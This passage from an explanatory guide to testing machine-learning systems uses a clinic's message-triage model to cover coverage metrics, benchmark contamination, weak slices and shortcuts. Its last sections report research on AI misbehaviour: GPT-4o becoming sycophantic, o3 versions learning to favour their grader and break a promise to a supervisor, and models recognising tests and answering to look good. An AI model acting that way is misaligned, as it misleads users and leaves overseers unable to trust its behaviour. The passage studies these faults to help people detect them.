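| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | about 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | about 265 seconds |

The combined method raised the yield from 15.89% to 20.45%, which matches the 4.56-point gain in the paper's abstract but not the 3.35% in its introduction. With basic neuron coverage, the search found only 15 more errors than the random method. That difference may well be chance, since two runs of the random method could easily differ by 50. The larger gains are probably real, but coverage may not be their only cause, because the guided search kept altering texts it had already altered, whereas the researchers describe the random method as altering the originals.

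For translation and summarisation, the combined guidance also made the models' output worse than random changes did, but it took more than two hours.

### What remains of the case for neuron coverage

Ren and colleagues conclude that current coverage criteria are useful for judging simple kinds of variety, but that their apparent value for finding errors is largely illusory. They suggest using coverage to choose which examples to label when there isn't time to label them all. Suppose there are 10,000 unlabelled messages from a fourth clinic, and a nurse can judge 300 of them. The tester could pick 300 that together reach as many sections of the neurons' ranges as possible, which would probably avoid choosing the same sort of prescription request over and over.

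This is a reasonable defence, but the experiments don't show that the tester needs to look at neurons to do this. The sets with little variety consisted mostly of near-copies, which a program could detect by comparing the texts. Once the messages have labels, she can count the urgent ones. Ren and colleagues didn't compare coverage with these simpler methods, or test whether choosing examples by coverage leads to better labels or models.

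Their way of measuring coverage may also miss neurons that respond strongly to only a few words in a long message, because it averages each neuron's activation over all the tokens. If a neuron responds to the word "swelling" with an activation of 10 and stays at 0 for the other 99 tokens, its average is 0.1. That is below the lowest threshold in the study, 0.25, so the neuron would count as uncovered. Ren and colleagues suggest that criteria designed for transformers might do better, for example by including the internal values that determine which words the model attends to.

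NLC is also hard to compute for large models because it compares every pair of neurons in a layer. A layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and Ren and colleagues expect that much larger models would require measuring only selected parts of the network.

### What a test report should list as covered

Aviation regulators are concentrating on evidence other than neuron coverage. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US regulator, the FAA, wants evidence about a model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of its data, among other things. The European regulator, EASA, expects test data to cover the whole range of conditions in which the system will operate.

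Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a coverage report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They studied a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided altitude difference, vertical speed and time to the closest approach into small ranges, which gave 192,000 combinations. Removing those they considered impossible or harmless left 76,416. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The method also lists every missing combination, so engineers know what to test next.

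A reader should also check which cases a study excludes. Stefani and colleagues removed cases in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Excluding them seems safe unless the system wrongly tells a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, a fault that testing them might reveal.

The clinic's report could follow the same pattern, with each entry stating both what the tests covered and what they missed:

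| What the report lists | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Tests exist for all four statements agreed with the nurses; three emergency signs on their list have only one wording each |
| Kinds of patient and message | 60 urgent messages in Spanish; none written by carers |
| Combinations of conditions | All 90 pairs of values, but only 110 of the 270 three-way combinations |
| Code around the model | 48 of 50 branches in the filter and queue software; the other two handle empty messages |
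| Exclusions | Messages with photographs, because the system refuses them |
| Neurons, if measured at all | The criterion, threshold and layers, how activations were averaged, and which data set the ranges |

Code coverage belongs in this table because people wrote the filter and the queue software, and an engineer can read the two branches the tests missed. Neuron coverage is optional, and readers need the details in the last row to interpret or reproduce the figure.

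The report should give the results separately from the coverage. Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once one case falls within it, even if the system handles that case incorrectly. They call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. To learn whether her tests would detect a fault, the clinic's tester needs another kind of check, such as deliberately adding faults to the system and counting how many the tests catch.

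## Keeping test items separate from the training data

A coverage report lists the kinds of message the tests include, but not whether the model met those messages in training. Suppose the clinic's supplier reports that the system marked 92% of 1,000 test messages correctly, half of them urgent and half routine. The tester compares these messages with the training data and finds that 300 have a copy or a close equivalent there. The system marked 297 of the 300 correctly (99%), but only 623 of the other 700 (89%):

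```
0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 89% = 92%
```

If most patients' messages will be new to the model, 89% is the better forecast. Readers can't work out the 89% from the overall 92%, because a system that scored 92% on both groups would have the same overall score.

The ten-point gap may not come entirely from training on the answers. Messages with a close equivalent in the training data tend to be common ones, such as a parent describing an ordinary cold, and the system might do well on those anyway.

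### How overlap arises

*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in the training data. In the clinic it could arise in four ways:

- Exact copies. A patient presses "send" twice, and the supplier puts one copy in the training data and the other in the test data.
- Semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. "My lips started swelling an hour after I took the new antibiotic" and "Had my first dose of amoxicillin at noon and by one my mouth had puffed up" don't share even two consecutive words.
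- Items from the same person or source. A patient writes four times about one rash, and the messages end up on both sides of the split.
- Tests older than the training cutoff. If the tester borrows practice cases from a nursing textbook of 2019, the underlying language model may have read them, answers included, before the supplier trained it on any messages.

Splitting messages at random makes the third kind almost certain. Suppose each message has a 20% chance of going into the test data. If one of the four messages about the rash goes there, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. The model can then match the patient's wording instead of judging the symptoms.

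Public tests can also enter training data in other ways. Developers often collect *benchmarks*, which are shared sets of test items for comparing models, by accident when they gather text from the web. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe two other routes in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. Many benchmarks reuse material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. And when testers send items to a company's model, the company may store them and train on them later.

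### Searching a model's training data

Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely count how many test items are duplicated in it. Olmo 3, a language model from the research institute AI2, is an exception because its training data is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched about 260 GB of this data for items from four benchmarks. They searched all the data from the later training stages, which teach the model to follow instructions, and a 1% sample of the far larger body of text from the earlier stage.

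They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content usually get similar vectors. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the length of one vector, √(3² + 4²).

Highly similar texts aren't always duplicates, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified up to 100 close matches per test item from each of five datasets. A pair counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item, even if the training item was more general. A stronger model then rechecked the flagged pairs.

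A search of the training data found at least one duplicate for every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 75.9% of items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. For example, one MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing.

To check the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. Even a low false alarm rate matters because one flagged pair is enough to count an item as contaminated. At 5% per pair, 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time, so the results depend heavily on the second check. The MBPP result is fairly safe, since the closest match alone was a duplicate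 for about 90% of items, compared with only 28% for CodeForces. On the other hand, the researchers searched so little of the early training text that they probably missed many duplicates.

They also ran the filters that developers use to remove test items from training data, and counted how many of the confirmed duplicate pairs each one caught:

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 13 words or word pieces, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
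| Shared run of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These filters look mainly for shared strings of text, so they would also miss the two messages about the swollen mouth. For MBPP, it is not obvious that developers should remove the duplicates, because flattening a list is an ordinary part of programming and it would be strange to test a model that had never seen it done.

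The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which AI2 had reported a score. AI2 has since fixed the error.

### Gains on items the model never saw

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much duplicates raise scores. They used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, because they had found no duplicates of them in Olmo 3's data. They made new versions of half the mysteries by retelling the story or changing clues that didn't affect the solution, and trained Olmo 3 on these with worked reasoning from a stronger model. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, both on the half used to make the new versions and on the other half. Training on exact copies had the same effect. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates changed the score by less than three points.

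A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. In the sample, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts for an MBPP item were true duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001). To match that rate, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four new versions of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained on ordinary examples alone.

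Calling this "realistic" is generous, because the rate comes from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, and the researchers applied it to mysteries with no known natural duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes, and part of its later lead appeared because the comparison model got worse. The two Qwen models are better evidence, since both already had a clear lead after five passes.

Most of the gains didn't carry over to related benchmarks. Olmo 3 stayed at about 28% on True Detective, another set of mysteries, and training on ZebraLogic didn't help with ARC-Challenge. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalization*. The evidence is thin, because random guessing scores about 24% on True Detective and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. Programming was an exception, since training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on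 HumanEval, a similar benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

The MuSR result undermines a common safeguard, in which a tester who learns that half of a benchmark has leaked reports the score on the other half as clean. For Olmo 3 that score would have been about 87%, some 21 points above the model's score before it saw any mysteries of this kind. Comparing the two halves wouldn't have raised suspicion, since the scores were nearly equal. The clinic could have the same problem if one nurse wrote 400 test messages and 200 of them leaked. The model might learn how this nurse describes emergencies, which would make the other 200 messages too easy, and the tester would need messages from another source.

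Whether such a gain is a fault depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If the test messages come from the clinic's own patients, learning how those patients write is a legitimate purpose of training. Spiesberger and colleagues accept the more general point that developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, and that the resulting models may be useful. But they say developers should then admit that test and training data are no longer separate, and that performance on familiar kinds of problem may not carry over to new ones.

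### Testing without the training data

The clinic's tester can read the 40,000 messages, but not the text that the underlying language model was first trained on. She can still choose test items that are less likely to appear in that text.

Recent items are the simplest choice, because a developer can't have trained a model on text that nobody had written yet. Zhang and colleagues recount that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones, which was an early warning about using older items. But a recently published problem isn't always new. Anand (2026) notes in *How Much Is Left Matters* that versions of several problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, were online before the contest. Items that are recent for one model may also be in the training data of the next.

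Private test items stay useful for longer than public ones, but readers have to trust whoever holds them. They also stop being private once the tester sends them to a supplier that stores its inputs, so the clinic should get a written promise that the supplier won't train on them.

Rewriting public items removes any help from familiar wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on law questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, dropped by 19.8 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. Some of that drop may be because indirect questions are harder. A model that has learned an item's content will still get the rewritten version right, because its meaning is the same.

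A tester can instead change the task so that the old answer becomes wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated such an experiment on 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%, though the altered tasks may also have been harder. To test a medical AI system, the tester could take a published case of chest pain and change one detail so that the correct diagnosis is just a pulled muscle.

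In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried a less direct method on 100 multiple-choice questions. Several copies of a model each deleted part of a question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant text, and another copy answered using their combined outputs. This should rarely produce better answers than passing on the full question, but for several models it sometimes did. Song and colleagues think the fragments led the model to recall memorised material. Processing each question several times may also have helped. Either way, they are right that two similar scores can deserve different degrees of confidence.

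Benchmark authors can add a *canary string*, a unique marker that developers can search for to filter test items out of the training data. If a model reproduces the marker, it has probably trained on a page that contained it. Zhang and colleagues point out that many copies of test items lack the marker, and that a page may mention the marker without including any test items.

### Detecting overlap from a model's behaviour

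One test for signs of memorisation gives a model the first part of a benchmark item and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Anand ran this test on seven models with recent AIME problems to see how often it raised false alarms. When the models received 80% of a problem, they completed the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases. The rate was still 6.2% for AIME 2026, which took place after the developers had released all seven models. Such problems often end with a short phrase like "Find m+n", which a model can guess. The models produced no exact matches when they received only 40% or 60% of a problem.

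The test can also miss contamination. Anand cites earlier research in which a model was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and completed more than half of the problems word for word. A model later derived from it showed almost no such recall, though it may have kept some of the benefit of having seen the problems in training.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test for benchmark items that have leaked into training data. Researchers gave four base models (models that had not yet gone through the later training stages) some solved examples and a new question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other items from the same benchmarks, none of which were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval with the reference solutions, including a typing error, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics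 problems, with the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last.

That calculation is deliberately harsh. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only about 20% of the items could still earn credit. The published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. The same rule would cut the clinic's score from 92% to 62%, although the system marks 89% of the new messages correctly. Even the 86% may be inflated, because the MuSR experiment showed that gains can spread to items that never leaked.

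A negative result from these tests is weak evidence that the data is clean, particularly for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Several methods worked at first, but after the models were trained further with reinforcement learning, detection fell towards chance while the scores stayed inflated. It is therefore hard to rule out contamination without the developer's own records of the training data.

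### What developers disclose

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 leading models with results published before September 2024 and found that only nine came with adequate information about overlap between training and test data. Four of the nine had public training data, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and figures.

A later, stricter audit, Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026), checked 41 releases from 17 families of models with public weights and found that none met its criterion for reporting overlap. The audit gave no credit for reports on only some benchmarks, so its result doesn't mean that disclosure fell from nine in thirty to zero. Fourteen of the releases also came with enough data or information for outsiders to investigate overlap themselves. However, newer versions often disclosed less about early training than the ones they replaced. Disclosure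 scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in 6.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

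The summary's most useful entry for testers is the latest date on which the provider collected data, because it helps them choose items that can't be in the training data. The summary lists the largest public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume, but it has no entry for overlap with test sets. Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. A benchmark of a few thousand questions is far too small for that, so a provider could train on all of it and describe it only in general terms.

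### Choosing a split and reporting overlap

The right way to divide the clinic's messages depends on what the score should predict:

| The score should predict results for | Keep on one side of the split |
|---|---|
| New problems from existing patients | All messages about the same episode of illness |
| New patients | All messages from the same patient or shared family account |
| A new clinic | All messages from the same clinic |
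| Next year's messages | Everything after a chosen date, for testing only |

These rules can be combined. The clinic might keep each patient on one side and also reserve the last three months for testing. The tester could then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the splitting rule before anyone trains the model.
2. Group exact copies and semantic duplicates, and put each group entirely on one side. If two patients describe the same common problem in their own words, decide in advance whether that counts, because grouping every cough together would leave the test data with no coughs at all.
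3. Once training is finished, search all the data the supplier used, including anything added later. Comparing 1,000 test messages with 40,000 training messages takes 40 million similarity calculations, which is little work for a computer.
4. Have a nurse or a language model judge the closest matches, and check a sample of the judgements by hand, including some pairs that the judge rejected.
5. Report the score for overlapping and new items separately, along with the matching rule, the number of items in each group and the estimated share of duplicates that the search missed.
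6. Test on some messages from a different source, in case the gains have spread to items without duplicates.

*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a paper on a small language model, briefly reports how its developers screened the training data for benchmark items. They rejected training examples that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark item and also scored at least 0.60 on a second measure of shared text. The final check removed 23 examples, of which 11 matched ARC-Challenge, 6 matched HellaSwag and 6 matched PIQA. The developers add that this doesn't prove there was no contamination, and that semantic duplicates could easily have passed both checks.

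Missed duplicates can change the result noticeably. Suppose the clinic's search found 300 overlapping messages but missed another 100, and the system marked 99 of the missed ones correctly. Then only 600 of the 700 messages counted as new were really new. The system marked 524 of those 600 correctly, so its accuracy on new messages was 87%, not the 89% measured on all 700. The tester can't search the underlying language model's training text at all, so the report should give the overlap with that text as unknown, not zero.

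## Using the training data to find where the system is likely to fail

The tester has read the clinic's 40,000 training messages to keep her test messages separate from them. The same reading can suggest which messages to write. She looks for four kinds of weak spot:

| Weak spot | How to find it | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with few examples | Count messages by language, age, clinic and medical problem, and count the urgent ones separately | A separate set of messages from that group, large enough to have its own error rate |
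| Features that go with a mark by accident | Compare the share of urgent messages with and without each phrase, signature or format | The same messages with and without the feature |
| Wrong marks, or marks that follow one clinic's habits | Compare how the clinics marked similar messages, and have a nurse mark a sample again | New messages of that kind, which a nurse judges afresh |
| Conditions missing altogether | Compare the data with a list from elsewhere, such as the nurses' emergency signs | A few messages for each missing item |

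Gaps in the training data are easy to overlook because nothing in the data points to them. A list of recently approved medicines would show which ones were approved after the clinic's messages were written. The messages may also contain few descriptions of crushing chest pain, because most people with that symptom ring for an ambulance instead of writing to a clinic, but the system still has to recognise the few who write.

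### How many messages a slice needs

A *slice* is a subgroup of inputs that share a feature, which the tester examines and reports separately. The tester counts 200 messages in Spanish, 0.5% of the training data, and 10 of them are urgent. A random test set of 2,000 messages would contain about 10 in Spanish, and there is a 61% chance that none of those would be urgent:

```
share that is both Spanish and urgent:  10 / 40,000 = 0.00025
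chance of none in 2,000 messages:       (1 − 0.00025)^2,000 ≈ 0.61
```

This test would therefore probably not detect a system that sent every urgent Spanish message to the routine queue. Even a set with ten urgent Spanish messages would reveal little about a system's true miss rate. In each row below, the system misses 10% of the messages, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate.

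| Urgent Spanish messages | Missed | Miss rate could plausibly be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |

For planning, she can approximate the number of urgent messages she needs as 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*², where *p* is the miss rate she expects and *m* is the margin of error she wants either way. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 140 messages. Halving the margin takes four times as many. With 140 urgent messages in each language, she would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 5% miss rate in English and a 15% miss rate in Spanish.

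She can't get 140 urgent Spanish messages by drawing at random, because she would have to draw about 560,000 messages. She can't test with the ten in the training data either, since the model has already learned from them. She could ask a clinic with more Spanish-speaking patients for old messages, or have several Spanish-speaking nurses write new ones. Translating English messages is quicker, but the results may not sound like what a Spanish-speaking patient would write. She also needs a set of routine messages to measure false alarms.

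The report should give results for the Spanish-language slice separately. If the system misses 5% of urgent messages in English and 15% in Spanish, a test set with 140 urgent messages in each language will give an overall miss rate of 10%. Across all the clinic's patients, the rate is about 5.05% because so few write in Spanish. Both overall rates understate how often the system misses urgent messages from patients who write in Spanish.

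### Rare groups are not always weak

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) tested how much a group's share of the training data affects accuracy on that group, using chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments. For each pair of groups, such as older and younger patients, Alloula, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eleven datasets of equal size, across which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%.

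The effect of including a group's examples in this further training varied widely. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it included any of them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any. Neither a group's share of the earlier training data nor the model's initial accuracy on the group consistently predicted which groups would benefit from more examples. Alloula and colleagues propose that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the two groups internally, and they found a correlation that supports this.

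If the clinic's underlying language model represents "se me hincha la garganta" much like "my throat is swelling", ten urgent training examples in Spanish may be enough. A low count is a good reason to test an area because the tester lacks evidence there, but it doesn't mean the system will fail.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In an influential early study of shortcuts, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. Of the images from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

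AUC is the chance that a network gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both places together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on images from each training hospital alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The network had probably learned to recognise the hospital. Of the images from these two sources, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of those with pneumonia and NIH supplied 80% of those without. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs looked like, gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from each source.

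Zech and colleagues then built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only how those patients were divided between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
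| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The balanced network had the worst result at the hospitals that supplied its training data and the best at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but a shortcut would produce this pattern.

A line of text could be a similar shortcut at the clinic. Suppose one of the three clinics uses an app that adds "Sent from my patient portal" to its 10,000 messages, and staff marked 14% of them urgent. The other two clinics marked only 2% of their 30,000 messages urgent. The tester could run 200 messages through the model with and without the line and count how many urgency marks change. She could also score the model on each clinic's messages separately, since the line can't help it tell messages from the same clinic apart, and test it on messages from a fourth clinic.

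Testing a model on data from another clinic won't expose a shortcut that works at every clinic. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it, so a model could learn to look for the tube and miss patients who still need one. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the model might do well in tests at other hospitals too. At the clinic, "thanks for ringing me back" may appear in many urgent messages because nurses had already phoned those patients. Deleting the phrase from test messages would show whether the model relies on it.

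### Labels that follow local habits

Part of the difference between the hospitals came from how they labelled images. Mount Sinai labelled an image positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. A network trained on such labels learns the labelling standard as well as the signs of the disease.

The clinic's tester can look for similar habits by comparing how the clinics marked the same kind of message. Suppose one clinic marked 4 of 80 messages about reactions to new medicines as urgent (5%), while the other two marked 59 of 95 (62%). The first clinic's patients may have had milder reactions, so she removes the old marks and the clinics' names and asks a nurse which of the 175 messages are urgent. If the nurse considers 50 of the first clinic's 80 messages urgent, the difference came mostly from how that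 clinic marked messages.

Held-back messages from that clinic wouldn't reveal the problem, because their marks follow the same habit. Testing on them would pass a model that had learned the habit and fail one that recognised the reactions. Casper and colleagues warn that test data can reinforce a dataset's biases in this way. Random slips matter less than habits because they give the model no pattern to learn, although if staff click the wrong button for 1% of messages, even a perfect system would score only about 99%.

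### Searching for weak slices

Instead of choosing the slices herself, the tester can use a program to search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly, which researchers call *slice finding*. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that early methods often relied on categories that somebody had already recorded. If the clinic never recorded whether a patient or a carer wrote each message, such a program can't compare the two. Later methods group inputs by the similarity of their internal representations.

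In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for groups of examples on which models that did well in one setting did badly in another. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on images from four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all these images, models that did better on the original sources also tended to do better on the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But they used a program to find 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest cavity.

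A small example shows how an average can hide this. Two models each mark 1,000 messages from a new clinic:

| Messages | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 770 from one group | 700 | 710 |
| 230 others | 220 | 180 |
| All 1,000 | 920 | 890 |

Model A does better overall but worse on 77% of the messages, so the clinic should compare suppliers' models on each important slice as well as on the total.

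The correlation was negative because the program chose images that reversed the usual pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against chance by choosing the images with one set of models and testing the result on others. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The study counted a group of images if the correlation was about −0.3 or lower, which means only that better models tended to do somewhat worse on it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, went further than this evidence when she told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data.

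Searching many slices also produces false alarms. If a tester checks 40 unrelated features and each has a 5% chance of looking important by accident, at least one will do so about 87% of the time. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) therefore looked for patterns in one half of their examples and reported only those that also appeared in the other half. When they shuffled a model's errors so that no real pattern remained, the search still found a pattern in 10% to 23% of simulated audits. Checking the other half cut this to between 3% and 9%.

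This caution makes real faults harder to confirm. With 115 to 160 examples in total, the method confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of simulations. The clinic's tester, however, can write more messages. If a search suggests that the system does badly on messages from carers, she can collect 140 new urgent messages from carers and measure the miss rate directly.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its training

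A tester can also start from an odd output and look for its cause in the training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Responses in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a training reward meant to encourage this style had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures.

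OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses in the Nerdy style, but the habit also spread to other responses. A tester who learns of a reward meant for one situation should therefore test the system both in that situation and outside it.

This case was easy to trace because a program can count mentions of goblins. Other methods try to estimate which training examples produced a particular output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that this is hard in large models because the effect of any one example is spread over a vast number of parameters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of method may give an incomplete picture. For the clinic, these methods are most useful for suggesting messages to test.

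Testers can also look for problems before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied data that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They used a model's internal features to find concepts that were more common in the preferred answers, such as a certain style or tone. The model might learn any of these concepts, so testers can test for each one. In the study, training on a widely used dataset called Dolci made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

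### Tests that come from the training objective

A tester can use the training objective to design tests even without the data. Take the clinic's −ln *p* penalty on each recorded mark, and suppose 100 training messages mention mild dizziness. Staff marked 30 of them urgent, but the model can't tell which 30. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives each message a 30% probability of being urgent. If the software marks a message urgent only above 50%, all 100 go to the routine queue, and the system misses 30 urgent patients even though the model did what it was trained to do. The tester should find and test kinds of message with mixed marks.

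Testers can also look for ways a model could score well without doing its job. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A tester who knew about this reward could have written messages in which the user is plainly wrong and checked whether the model agreed. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

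Testing is harder when a model could be pursuing either of two aims that normally produce the same behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, often a program or another model, scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

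*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two aims by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. A second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies write code the way they believe the grader prefers, the grader's preference is influencing them more than the users' preference is.

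The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The documents had to describe two parties in conflict because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference often generalised it to the other parties. Højmark and colleagues used three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They also swapped the two parties' preferences in each pairing, which made 36 copies of each version. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from the earliest version to the latest, while results for the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little.

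The next test created a more serious conflict by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

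An outsider with only a chat window could not have designed this test. The researchers needed to know that a grader had scored the model, and roughly what it rewarded, to decide which beliefs to set against each other. They needed the saved versions to show that the tendency grew during training. They also needed to train the model further, because stating the grader's preference in a prompt is unreliable. In some trials, models identified such a prompt as a test and gave the answer they predicted would look best. Outsiders can repeat part of the method on models with public weights, but without saved versions they can't tell when a tendency developed.

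Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Further training that taught gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

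The o3 results come from versions without safety training and mostly from coding tasks, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The increase was also smaller and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. Still, a late version that keeps its promise 91% of the time under one belief and 13% under the other has not learned to value promises reliably. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends checking for this tendency during training as well as after release.

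### Tests that ignore the training data

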